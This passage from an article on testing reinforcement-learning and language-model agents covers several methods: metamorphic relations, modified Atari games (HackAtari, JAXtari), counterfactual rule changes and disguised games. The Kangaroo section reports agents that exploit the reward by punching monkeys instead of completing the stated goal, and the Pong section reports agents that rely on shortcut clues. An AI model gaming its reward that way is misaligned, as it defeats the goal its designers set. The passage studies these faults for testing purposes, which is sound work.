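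Eisenhut and colleagues computed these limits automatically, for planning problems in which the program has a complete description of the rules. Their simplest method compared each state with at most ten altered versions, because the policies were slow to run. It flagged 11% of the states as faulty in the Gripper domain, while all the methods in the study combined flagged 84%. In the Satellite domain, the figures were 43% and 58%. Another method stored the best known cost of every state, used the relation to update related states, and added a conventional search. It matched or beat every other method in eight of the nine domains. Metamorphic relations seem to have worked better in these tests as a supplement to search than on their own.

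### Agents that do not know the map

*Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to simulated household robots. Under one of its four relations, adding an intermediate goal should not shorten the trip. One agent took 367 steps to find a toilet, but 113 when it had to go somewhere else first. Another relation covers changes to the lighting or the furniture's materials. In one bedroom, an agent needed 149 steps to find the bed in bright light and 44 in dim light, where the bed stood out better against its surroundings. On average, 31.9% of the tests produced a violation.

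Each of these pairs proves that a shorter route existed. Dimming the light does not create new routes, so the 44-step route was also available in bright light. But the robots did not know the layout of the homes they were searching, and a sensible search can take a longer route by bad luck. Wu and colleagues explain one violation by the extra information about the home that the agent gained from a detour.

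The test counts a violation whenever the second trip is shorter. If a change altered the trip's length only at random, the second trip would still be shorter about half the time, so the 31.9% violation rate does not measure how often the agents searched badly.

The relation for detours becomes sound if the tester compares averages over many homes. An agent could choose the detour anyway, so forcing it cannot beat the best search strategy on average. The same is true of narrowing the camera's view, another rule change, since an agent could always ignore the edges of a wide picture. If a narrower view shortened the average trip, the agent would be making poor use of the wider one. A single pair of runs leaves the same doubt as a single random seed, because a choice that led to a longer trip this time may still have been the right one.

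### Directional changes need a stated quantity

In the example from Gross and colleagues, a policy that lands a spacecraft should use more thrust under stronger gravity. Whether this relation holds depends on how the tester measures thrust. If a vertical descent begins and ends at rest and the fuel's weight is negligible, the average thrust must equal the craft's weight, or the craft would still be moving at the end. Every policy that lands softly therefore satisfies the relation for average thrust, so testing the relation adds nothing to checking for a soft landing.

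Total thrust is the weight multiplied by the duration. If gravity doubles and the policy lands in less than half the time, perhaps because it hovered too long under the original gravity, total thrust falls. A tester who expected it to rise would report a fault in a good landing.

A third option is to compare the thrust at the same height and speed under normal and stronger gravity. Stronger gravity requires earlier braking, but the landing agent observes its own motion and not the strength of gravity, so a policy that reacts only to its current observation must choose the same action under both. A directional relation is useful when the tester can derive which way a specific quantity should change and the agent has the information it needs to respond.

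### Small changes of the starting state

A well-trained driving agent that starts a few centimetres further left should steer almost as before. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MDPMORPH*, built a set of nine general relations largely around this idea:

- Three relations add noise to the starting state, shift it or rescale it, and require nearly the same first action. If the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, the action must be identical.
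- Three make the same changes and require the two runs to end in nearly the same states.
- One requires a longer run to earn more reward than a shorter run from the same start.
- Two repeat a run from the same start and require similar states or similar rewards throughout.

The relations rest on three assumptions. The agent must be deterministic and have no memory, so that the same state always produces the same action. Noise in the environment must be the only source of chance. And the environment must be smooth, in the sense that small differences have limited effects. For a fixed action a, if T(s, a) is the state that follows s, there must be a constant L such that

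‖T(s, a) − T(s′, a)‖ ≤ L‖s − s′‖.

This limits how far two runs can drift apart in one step, but the limit is loose over many steps. With L = 1.1 and the same actions in both runs, a difference of a millimetre could grow to almost 14 metres in 100 steps. The runs end close together only if the policy also corrects deviations, which good policies do in some tasks but don't need to do in others.

An agent's decisions can also change abruptly when its surroundings change smoothly. If an obstacle lies straight ahead, a good driver passes it on the left or the right, and a tiny shift in the starting point can decide which. An agent with a fixed list of actions must switch from one to another at some point, and two starting points on opposite sides of that point will break the relation however close they are. Li and colleagues limited the changes to 0.02 in these cases to make such breaks unlikely.

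The relation that a longer run should earn more depends on how the task is scored. It suits a task that gives points for every second of good driving, but not a maze that deducts 1 point per step, where a longer run always earns less.

To measure how well the relations detect faults, Li and colleagues damaged trained agents, for example by shuffling neural network weights or disabling a layer. They made 80 damaged copies for each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs. On average, a relation detected 73% of the damaged agents on the pole task, 93% on the landing task and 87% on the walking task. Every damaged agent broke at least one relation. The most reliable relation, which detected 96–97% on each task, compares the rewards of two runs from the same start, so it doesn't change the environment.

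Much of the damage was severe. The original agents completed 90–96% of their attempts, while the median damaged agent completed none on the pole and walking tasks and 53% on the landing task. On the three tasks, only 4, 0 and 5 of the 80 copies matched or beat the original's completion rate. Counting completed attempts would therefore have identified about as many damaged agents as the best relation did. The detection rates are weak evidence of how well the relations would detect subtler faults, such as a shortcut that works perfectly in the training environment.

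The thresholds make shortcuts even harder to find. "Nearly the same" needs a number, and Li and colleagues fitted it to the original agent, which they presumed correct. The threshold starts at zero, rises whenever the original agent breaks the relation and falls slightly when it does not, until the original agent passes every test. Suppose that agent steers by a billboard that stood beside every training road. A small shift in the starting point changes its view of the billboard and swings its steering by 30 degrees, where a sound agent would adjust by 2. Because the original agent is presumed correct, the fitting procedure raises the threshold above 30 degrees, and the agent passes, as does any later version that steers by the billboard.

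Li and colleagues accept this limit and recommend fitted thresholds only for checking later versions of an agent against the current one. A tester who knows the task well enough can set the threshold by hand, for example at 5 degrees, and the billboard agent would then fail. But the starting states also come from the range the agent saw in training, so they cannot expose an assumption that holds throughout that range. An ordinary held-out test set has the same limitation.

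## Do trained game-playing agents depend on accidents of their environment?

If a hidden assumption holds everywhere in training, a tester can expose it only by creating a situation where it fails. Atari video games are convenient for this because they have been a standard benchmark for reinforcement learning for over a decade, and researchers usually test an agent on the same unaltered game it trained on.

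### The wrong paddle in Pong

Pong is a simple form of table tennis. The agent moves a paddle up and down on the right of the screen, the computer moves one on the left, and the first to reach 21 points wins. The score is the agent's points minus the computer's, so it runs from −21 to 21. The stated task is to get the ball past the opponent.

The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay, and the correlation between their heights is above 99%. An agent can therefore work out the ball's height from the opponent's paddle alone. This shortcut relies on the hidden assumption that the opponent's paddle is always level with the ball.

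*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) gave early reason to suspect that trained agents depend on accidents of their environment. It compared agents trained against a computer opponent that always tracked the ball with agents trained against one that moved at random while the ball was travelling away from it. The first group seemed to play much better, and the paper suggested that they were using the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position.

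*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose decisions a person can read. The agent receives a list of objects instead of a picture, calculates relations such as the distance between two objects, and chooses an action with a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions. In Pong, the tree relied on a shortcut, comparing the heights of the two paddles and largely ignoring the ball. When the opponent's paddle was hidden but still playing, the agent did no better than random play. Ordinary agents that learn from the screen image failed just as badly. Removing the opponent from the list of objects produced agents that could play both the normal game and the version with the hidden paddle.

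### Freezing the paddle

Hiding the paddle also makes the screen look different, which might confuse an agent for other reasons. A stricter test keeps both paddles in view and breaks only the link between the opponent and the ball. The source code of the Atari games is not public, but a tester can change a game during play by overwriting the memory cells where the emulator, a program that imitates the old console, stores the game's state. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) used this method in *HackAtari* to build a collection of modified games.

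Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two cells, 21 and 50. Writing to cell 21 moves the paddle, but writing to cell 50 has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step. At every step, the modified game compares the ball's current and previous positions. If the ball is heading for the agent, the game resets the opponent's paddle to the height at which it last hit the ball. Once the agent returns the ball, the opponent's paddle moves normally again.

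Freezing the opponent's paddle does not alter the ball's flight, so an agent that follows the ball can return it as before. But agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, scored an average of 16.0 in normal Pong and −12.6 against the frozen paddle.

The change is not quite a relaxation, because the frozen paddle will usually be out of position for the agent's next shot but may happen to be where the ball arrives. New PPO agents trained on the modified game scored 18.1, so the modified game is winnable.

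### Why attention maps had not revealed it

An importance map, or attention map, highlights the parts of the picture that most affect a network's choice of action, but it does not show how the network uses them. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues found that maps for image-based agents highlighted the ball and both paddles. Such a map could come from an agent that plays sensibly, following the ball while also tracking its opponent, or from one that follows the opponent.

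In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) found that while the ball approached their strong Pong agent, the saliency map showed little except the agent's own paddle. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability, since the ball and the opponent moved deterministically. This explanation was close, but it did not identify the opponent's paddle as the clue the agent was using. As long as the opponent's paddle and the ball move together, an agent that follows either one plays in much the same way, so a tester has to make them move separately to find out which one the agent follows.

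### Seventeen games and a comparison with people

Farebrother and colleagues showed in 2018 that agents trained with DQN, an early deep-learning method for Atari, did poorly on more complex versions of the games they had been trained on. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) point out that such a failure is ambiguous, because the new version may simply be harder. So they used an enlarged HackAtari to look for changes that make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged.

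They tested agents trained with six algorithms: DQN, three algorithms based on it, PPO and IMPALA. Each agent had trained on 200 million frames of the original game, or about 39 days of play at 60 frames a second. It then played one to four variations of that game with no further training. Across 17 games, every algorithm's overall score dropped significantly on the variations.

For 15 of the games, they also recruited people online to play the original and one variation. Each person practiced a single game for 10–15 minutes, then played 15 scored minutes of the original and 15 of the variation. The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another. Average human scores were higher on the variation than on the original in 13 games and lower in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA was among the most robust of the image-based agents, but its score above random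 play fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games.

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes after its shot | −15.2 → −12.2 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 8.4 → 10.3 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing: the player's boxer turns red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
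| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Space Invaders: shields move 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

Agents that receive objects instead of raw images coped better with changes of colour. Turning the boxer red made the image-based PPO agent play very badly, but five of the six object-based agents stayed within about a point of their original scores, and the other fell from 94 to 80. The decision-tree agents' performance fell by less than 30% on nine of the 15 games. In Pong, two agents that saw the objects with the background removed still beat the frozen paddle, though their scores fell from 18 and 19 to 12. Changes to the gameplay remained a problem, and none of the object-based agents scored a point in Kangaroo once the monkeys and coconuts were removed.

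### What the human scores can prove

If people who have learned a game do at least as well after a change, the change has not made the game harder, so an agent that has learned the same game should also do at least as well. Human scores take the place of the proof that a relaxation provides, which makes them useful for changes that are hard to analyse mathematically.

The human results are more useful for this purpose in some games than in others. In six of the 13 games where people improved, the 95% confidence intervals before and after the change do not overlap. In the other seven, including Pong, Breakout and Boxing, they do, although comparing each person's two scores might give a clearer result. The Pong players were also losing heavily before the change, averaging −15, so their scores had little room to fall, unlike those of an agent averaging 18.

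A higher score can also reflect more generous scoring. In Asterix, the variation replaces the hero with his friend Obelix, and a random player's score rises from 219 to 2,063. The human score rises from 1,358 to 20,384, and much of that increase may also come from the scoring.

The people also had some advantages over the agents. They always played the original first, so they had more practice by the time they reached the variation, though Blüml and colleagues suspect that fatigue hurt the Ms. Pac-Man players. They could keep learning during the 15 minutes, while the agents' policies were fixed. The instructions also seem to have described the change, since the sample page for Freeway states that all cars are stopped.

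These doubts matter little where the change is obviously helpful. Crossing a road is easier when the cars have stopped, regardless of what a user study finds. Still, knowing that a game has become easier doesn't explain why an agent fails at it. Blüml and colleagues attribute the failures to shortcuts, but at least two other explanations are possible.

### Narrowing a failure down to one assumption

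An agent may fail because the picture looks unfamiliar, because its skill is too narrow for the new situation, or because it relied on a shortcut. A tester can tell these causes apart by making further changes to the environment.

| Possible cause | Follow-up test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar picture | Alter a similar number of pixels in something irrelevant | The score falls about as much |
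| Narrow skill | Keep the change, but arrange the game so that the old actions still work | The score recovers |
| Shortcut | Move the suspected clue and leave everything else alone | The agent's actions follow the clue |

Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of blocks, shows how to test whether an agent fails merely because the picture is unfamiliar. When Blüml and colleagues turned all the blocks red, the PPO agent scored 413, slightly more than its usual 391. When they turned the paddle and ball red, it scored 4. The blocks cover far more of the screen, so the agent failed because of how the paddle or ball looked, not merely because the picture had changed. The next step is to recolour the paddle and ball one at a time, and to check that they still stand out in the small greyscale image the agent receives.

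Two other papers use more systematic recolouring. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recolours the bricks in one Breakout test, and the score display and upper wall in another. It keeps the number of changed pixels similar in both tests. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers all 25 combinations of five player colours and five block colours, so a tester can vary either colour while holding the other fixed.

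The Space Invaders results show why it is useful to test a change at more than one size. Moving the shields one pixel to the right cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314, and moving them three pixels cut it to 475. People often do not notice such a small shift. PPO scored 1,406 in the unmodified game, 1,533 after the one-pixel shift, and 1,158 after the three-pixel shift, so the dependence on the shields' exact position comes from the DQN agent, not the game.

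**Ms. Pac-Man** looks more like a case of narrow skill, since an agent trained in one maze has no reason to learn how to find its way through others. In the first HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues found that PPO agents trained in the original maze scored 2,312 there and 456 in a different one, while agents trained in the different maze reached 2,228. The algorithm could learn either maze, but what it learned in the original was of little use in the other. This is a fault only if the stated task is to clear mazes in general, in which case the agent relied on the hidden assumption that the layout never changes.

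**Kangaroo** has a different explanation. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. But punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, and Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tended to do that instead. Removing the monkeys takes away the source of those points. The agents had done what earned the most reward, so the main fault is in the reward function.

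New PPO agents trained on the modified games won easily against Pong's frozen paddle but still scored zero on Kangaroo without its dangers. A change can thus make a game easier for a person who knows the goal but harder for an algorithm that has to find its first reward by chance. The original agent's zero on the modified Kangaroo is therefore poor evidence that it had used a misleading clue.

Pong remains the most convincing case of a shortcut. Freezing the opponent's paddle leaves the correct actions unchanged, so narrow skill can't explain why the agent misses the ball. The decision tree shows the comparison between the paddles directly, and removing the opponent's position fixed the problem. The evidence is less direct for image-based agents, because nobody can read their reasoning and a frozen paddle is also an unusual sight that could cause misses by itself. A tester could distinguish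 these explanations by replaying the same shot with the opponent frozen at several heights. If the agent's paddle ends up higher whenever the opponent's is higher, the agent is following the opponent. If its misses show no pattern, the unusual image is probably the cause.

Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that the variations have no common scale of difficulty, which makes it hard to interpret the size of a drop in performance. They also note that Atari's stylised graphics may not represent more realistic settings, and that developers may start to tune agents to the published variations.

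### Agents that adapt better

Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, got better results by changing how they describe the objects to the agent. Object-based agents usually receive positions measured from a corner of the screen. Derstroff and colleagues subtracted the position of the player's own character from that of every object. If the whole scene shifts by an amount b, then

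(pᵢ + b) − (p₀ + b) = pᵢ − p₀,

where pᵢ is the position of an object and p₀ that of the player's character. The agent receives exactly the same input as before the shift, so this invariance relation holds for every possible scene and does not depend on what the agent has learned.

Shifting the scene lowered the scores of agents with relative positions by 1–5% and those of agents with absolute positions by 44–50%. An image-based PPO agent lost 88%. Shuffling the list of objects lowered the scores of agents built on a simple network by 85–93%, whichever kind of position they received, because they relied on each object keeping its place in the list. Agents built on a transformer, a type of network that here ignores the order of its inputs, were unaffected.

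They then tried one HackAtari variation on each of ten games. Agents with relative positions lost only 4–7%, compared with 30–62% for those with absolute positions. But the image-based PPO agent also lost only 7%, so these results don't establish that relative positions solve the problem. The choice of variations partly explains the PPO agent's small loss. In Pong, the variation deletes the opponent from the list of objects but leaves the picture unchanged, so it doesn't test an image-based agent, and the PPO agent scored 17 both before and after.

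Of the object-based agents, the two given absolute positions fell from 18 to about −20 in the same version of Pong, while the two given relative positions kept their scores. How a designer describes the scene can therefore affect whether an agent comes to depend on the opponent's paddle.

The averages also obscure some failures. Derstroff and colleagues used the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the results, so a large drop in one game out of ten hardly affects it. For example, the score of the transformer agent with relative positions fell from 2,449 to 214 in a new Ms. Pac-Man maze. Relative positions stopped the agent from depending on where things are on the screen, but did not teach it to navigate.

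Editing a game's memory lets testers break only some assumptions. It mostly works for switching things off, and it cannot move the ladders in Kangaroo because the game does not store their positions in memory. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that testers can edit the rules directly. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games still mostly did worse on modified versions, and rarely did better.

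The rewritten games also run much faster. An agent can train on 100 million steps in under an hour on a single graphics processor, so checking whether a new agent can learn the modified game takes little computation. Testers can also write new variations when they need them, which reduces the risk that developers will tune their agents to a fixed set.

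## Do language-model agents follow the rules they are given or the rules they remember?

Unlike an agent trained only on Pong, a language model has been trained on text about thousands of games. When given the rules of a game, it can follow those rules or rely on what it learned about similar games. If both lead to the same moves, a tester can't tell which one the model is using.

Two kinds of rule change help, and the game of Nim illustrates both. Two players take turns removing one or more stones from one of the piles. Suppose a pile of 1 and a pile of 3 remain, and whoever takes the last stone loses. The only winning move is to take all 3, which forces the opponent to take the last stone.

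- In a **disguised game**, the rules are the same but the surface differs. The tester replaces the piles with light bulbs of brightness 1 and 3, and whoever switches off the last light loses. The winning move is still to switch off the brighter bulb, so this is an invariance relation.
- In an **altered game**, the surface is familiar but a rule differs. The tester keeps the stones but announces that whoever takes the last one wins. The only winning move is now to take 2 stones, leaving two piles of 1. An agent that takes 3 is playing by the old rule.

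Changing a game's appearance but not its rules can show that an agent depends on how the game looks, but not whether the agent would follow a stated rule over a remembered one, because the two rules are still the same.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three other models of the time on 11 tasks and on altered versions of them. One altered task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where 45 + 36 is 82 instead of 81. In another, the models judged whether the first four moves of a chess game were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped starting places. After the swap, White can open by moving a knight to g3 but not to f3, a common first move in ordinary chess.

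The models usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the originals. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

A model might fail an altered task because it misunderstood the new rule. To check this, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 simpler questions that also depended on the rule, such as where the knights and bishops start. GPT-4 usually answered correctly, so it had understood the change but could not apply it reliably.

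The altered task might also be harder for anyone. Base 11 needs an extra digit, for example, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. But the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. This suggests familiarity mattered as well as difficulty. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it.

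Models that did well on an original task also tended to do well on its altered version. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that some of the skill carried over, so the drop does not mean that the models were only reciting. In a similar dispute about analogies that use a shuffled alphabet, Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied to critics in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) with evidence that models could solve the shuffled versions too.

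Later models reason at length before they answer, which helps in some tests. When *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) asked models to count the pieces on altered chess starting boards, three reasoning models scored above 26% and two others below 10%. These models are poor at counting in general, so memory of the usual board may explain only part of the failure. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), models without reasoning played no better than random in positions unlike normal games. Reasoning improved play, but less in unfamiliar positions than in familiar ones.

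Reasoning can also lead a model back to the old rule. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 and the open-weight Qwen3-32B on slightly altered versions of famous puzzles, and both models fell back on the standard solutions. One puzzle resembled the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. The prompt stated that the puzzle was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, but the model treated this as a typo.

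*TuringSpace* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-weight models solving interactive CAPTCHAs. In 66% of the cases it analysed, the model acted on an assumption about how such puzzles usually work that nothing on the screen supported. The share was 41% in the shortest quarter of the reasoning traces and 85% in the longest. Harder puzzles could produce both longer reasoning and more unsupported assumptions, so this does not prove that longer reasoning causes them.

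*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested how well six models could work out the consequences of a premise that is false in the real world. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were the strongest, but all six were far from perfect. The models did better on scientific or technical scenarios, where more stable mechanisms govern what follows from the premise.

### Tic-tac-toe in disguise

Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested whether models play tic-tac-toe equally well in four disguises:

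- **Hidden:** the markers are B and W instead of X and O, and the prompt does not name the game.
- **Magic square:** the players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins.
- **Plus 5:** the numbers run from 6 to 14, and the winning total is 30.
- **Story:** the players want to cross a river 15 units wide. They take turns claiming jump lengths from 1 to 9, and three lengths that add up to exactly 15 win.

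In the magic square, the numbers 1 to 9 fill a three-by-three grid (rows 2 7 6, 9 5 1 and 4 3 8) so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. No other three numbers from the grid add up to 15, so claiming a number is equivalent to marking a square.

Nine models played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent, moving first in half of them. The table gives the percentage of moves that were among the best available, excluding positions where every move was equally good.

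| Model | Ordinary | Hidden | Magic square | Plus 5 | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 87.1 | 88.8 | 78.5 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 70.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 77.9 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 92.3 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 95.6 | 100 | 98.6 | 72.1 |
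| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 98.2 | 100 | 93.7 | 95.9 |

Performance was largely unchanged, and the plain magic square seemed slightly easier than the ordinary game. The main exceptions were two models that lost more than 20 points on the river story and two that lost about 10 when the numbers went up by 5. No disguise hurt every model, but these four results violate the invariance relation. Some of them may be false alarms, since rules stated more strangely are easier to misread. A comprehension check like the one from 2023 would show whether a model misunderstood the river story or understood it and played badly.

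Good play in a disguised game can still come from memory, because a model can recognise tic-tac-toe from its rules, translate the position back and recall a good move. Summaries of the models' reasoning show that they often did recognise the game. Gemini 3.1 Pro named it in at least 83% of its summaries under every disguise, and Qwen 3.5 named it in over 99% under the two mildest disguises.

Rada and Lisý nevertheless attribute the remaining mistakes more to reasoning during play than to faulty recall. Their best evidence is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which named the game in 92% of summaries for the magic square and 26% after 5 was added to each number, yet 99.1% of its moves were among the best in both versions. But a model can recognise a game without naming it, and Flash Lite played worst in the river story, where it named the game least often (19%). Comparing its moves with and without recognition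 within a single disguise would be more informative.

The disguises made the models produce more tokens (word fragments) per move. GPT-5.4 produced about 810 per move in the ordinary game and 3,590 in the river story. A model with a tight limit on its reasoning might therefore fail an invariance test that it would pass with a looser one.

The same experiments include a relaxation that replaces the perfect opponent with one that sometimes makes mistakes. An agent that can draw against the perfect opponent should do no worse against a weaker one. GPT-OSS drew 80 of 100 ordinary games against the perfect opponent but only 68 against a weaker one, and the number of games that ended in an illegal or unreadable move rose from 8 to 23. Rada and Lisý suggest that the weaker opponent's mistakes led to positions that were rare in the training data.

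Nim gave similar results. Most models stayed close to perfect when light bulbs or fleeing characters replaced the piles. Scores dropped most when players added stones up to a target instead of removing them, with GPT-OSS's score falling from 98.0% to 91.7%.

### Learning rules that nobody states

A game with hidden rules tests whether a model can correct its expectations through experience, rather than whether it follows rules it has been given. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) designed 20 templates for text games with unfamiliar or deliberately counterintuitive rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but hard work does not. They used text because scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar visual games, also depend on the model's visual perception.

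Each agent played each game five times, or ten times for the five hardest games, and could use its earlier attempts. Li and colleagues repeated this in three separate trials. A score of 100 matches the game's reference score, which is the proven maximum in most games and an estimate or partial result in the rest. The gain is the average score over the last few attempts minus the average over the first few.

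| Model | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2 | +19.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.2 | +17.1 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 41.1 | +14.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 39.9 | +10.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38.2 | +14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35.6 | +15.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 22.3 | +9.2 |

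All eleven models improved. Li and colleagues checked that the improvement came from experience by comparing agents that could read their full history with agents that forgot everything between attempts. Kimi K3 gained 16.9 points with its history and 0.3 without it. Claude Opus 5 gained 11.4 points with its history and lost 5.1 without it.

The human volunteers, 21 to 30 students per game, averaged 31.2 and gained 10.4. Ten of the eleven models beat both figures. The best human player in each game reached a higher peak than any agent (84.3 on average, against 80.1 for Opus 5.5 in the same setup), but this comparison favours the humans because it picks the best of more than 20 people after the fact.

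Half of the templates have a version in which the menus, guests or layouts change between attempts while the underlying rule stays the same. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when the same situation repeated, but by 2.2 when it changed. Opus 5's improvement fell only from 4.1 to 3.5. Some slowing is reasonable, since an agent that sees the same situation again can repeat what worked, but the differences between models are more revealing. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, GPT-5 Mini kept serving the first dish on the menu even though the king had rejected dishes in that position. Opus 5 worked out which features the king liked and looked for them on new menus.

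Agents can also form new hidden assumptions as they play. In a gem-combining game, one agent tried to combine jade with opal and failed. The program that manages its memory then added an instruction never to combine gems of that level or the one above. This ruled out combinations the agent had not tried, including one that would have worked.

Knowing a rule doesn't guarantee using it well. At an inn with taboos about who may sleep where, Opus 5 stated the relevant taboos correctly but filled the rooms so greedily that a later guest had nowhere safe to stay. A high score doesn't prove knowledge either. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* that task completion was a poor guide to what agents knew about their surroundings.

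These scores don't show how much the models' expectations hurt their performance. A model may score low on its first attempt at the office game because it expects hard work to earn promotion or because it doesn't know the rule. A matching game in which hard work does earn promotion would separate the two explanations.

### Rules that change during play

Sometimes the remembered rule is one the agent learned a few minutes ago. In the puzzle game Baba Is You, players change the rules by rearranging blocks of text. *Baba is LLM* (van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn, 2025) found that GPT-4o did better than smaller models, which struggled to apply the changes.

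In Baba Is You the new rule is visible on the screen, but *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes a hidden rule without telling the agent. For example, an agent guarding a computer network might see a set of readings and have to choose one of four responses, from mild to drastic. The hidden rule determines which readings matter and in which direction. Partway through, a different reading replaces one of those that matter, and the effect of another is reversed. The agent can invent test cases at any time to see how well each response would do.

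Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 across 256 episodes, GPT-6 Sol 61.9 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 52.9, on a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100. The other five models scored below 40. Leaving the rule unchanged raised scores by 6.2 points on average and DeepSeek's by 14.7, but barely affected GPT-6 Sol's. Even an ideal agent would lose some points when the rule changes, because it needs evidence to detect the change, so not all of this loss comes from continuing to follow the old rule.

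The agents' main weakness was gathering evidence. When Wang and colleagues let them keep the earlier cases and results in view, scores rose by an average of 9.4 points, even though the rule still changed. DeepSeek ran more test cases than any other model, and after the change it repeated more of its earlier ones, but it scored below Gemini and GPT-6 Sol.

### Rewording a request and rearranging a room

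A request to book a meeting or flight can be reworded without changing the task. *ReliabilityBench* reworded the requests for 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The lighter changes replaced words with synonyms, rewrote dates or reordered conditions. The heavier ones added irrelevant details or corrections, or paraphrased the whole request. A program then checked the final state of the calendar, booking or order.

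Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% on the original wording to 88.1% on the heavier changes (from 5 failures in 160 runs to 19). GPT-4o did about as well on the heavier changes (88.8%). Both models are old, and the runs cover only 20 tasks. Half of the planned runs also included simulated faults such as timeouts. These were equally common for every wording, so they can't alone explain the drop, but they may have made it larger or smaller.

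Checking the final state doesn't guarantee that the rewording didn't change the task. One task is to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris, where one flight costs 300 and another costs 500. If a paraphrase dropped the word "cheapest", booking the more expensive flight would satisfy the new request, but the check would still count it as a failure.

The simulated household robots that Wu and colleagues tested in 2025 are trained navigation policies, not chat models. Their four relations cover changes of position, action, condition and scene, and all of them expect the changed trip to be no shorter than the original:

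- **Position:** the robot heads for a different object during the first quarter of the trip. This produced a shorter trip in 33.6% of tests.
- **Action:** the tester replaces one action halfway through, for example turning right instead of left, and the robot continues from there (20.3%).
- **Condition:** the camera's view becomes narrower (36.9%).
- **Scene:** the lighting or the materials in the room change (37.0%).

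Replacing a left turn with a right turn shortened one trip by more than 40 steps, though this may have been luck, as with the detours described earlier.

The scene relation misses some wasted steps. The test counts only the cases where the second trip is shorter, but new lighting leaves the routes unchanged, so a longer second trip is wasteful too.

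## Which changes to a reward function should leave the best behaviour unchanged?

The Atari agents that punched monkeys in Kangaroo instead of climbing to the joey were doing what earned the most points. The fault was in the reward function, and a tester can look for such faults without studying any trained agent. The tester works out the best policy for a reward, changes the reward or the environment, and works out the best policy again. Some changes to a reward never affect the best policy, while others leave it unchanged only under certain rules. A designer who relies on those rules without stating them has made a hidden assumption.

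### Multiplying the reward and adding a constant

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the best policy. If the agent loses 10 points for each step in the maze instead of 1, it loses 120 points on a 12-step route instead of 12, but that route is still better than a 14-step one.

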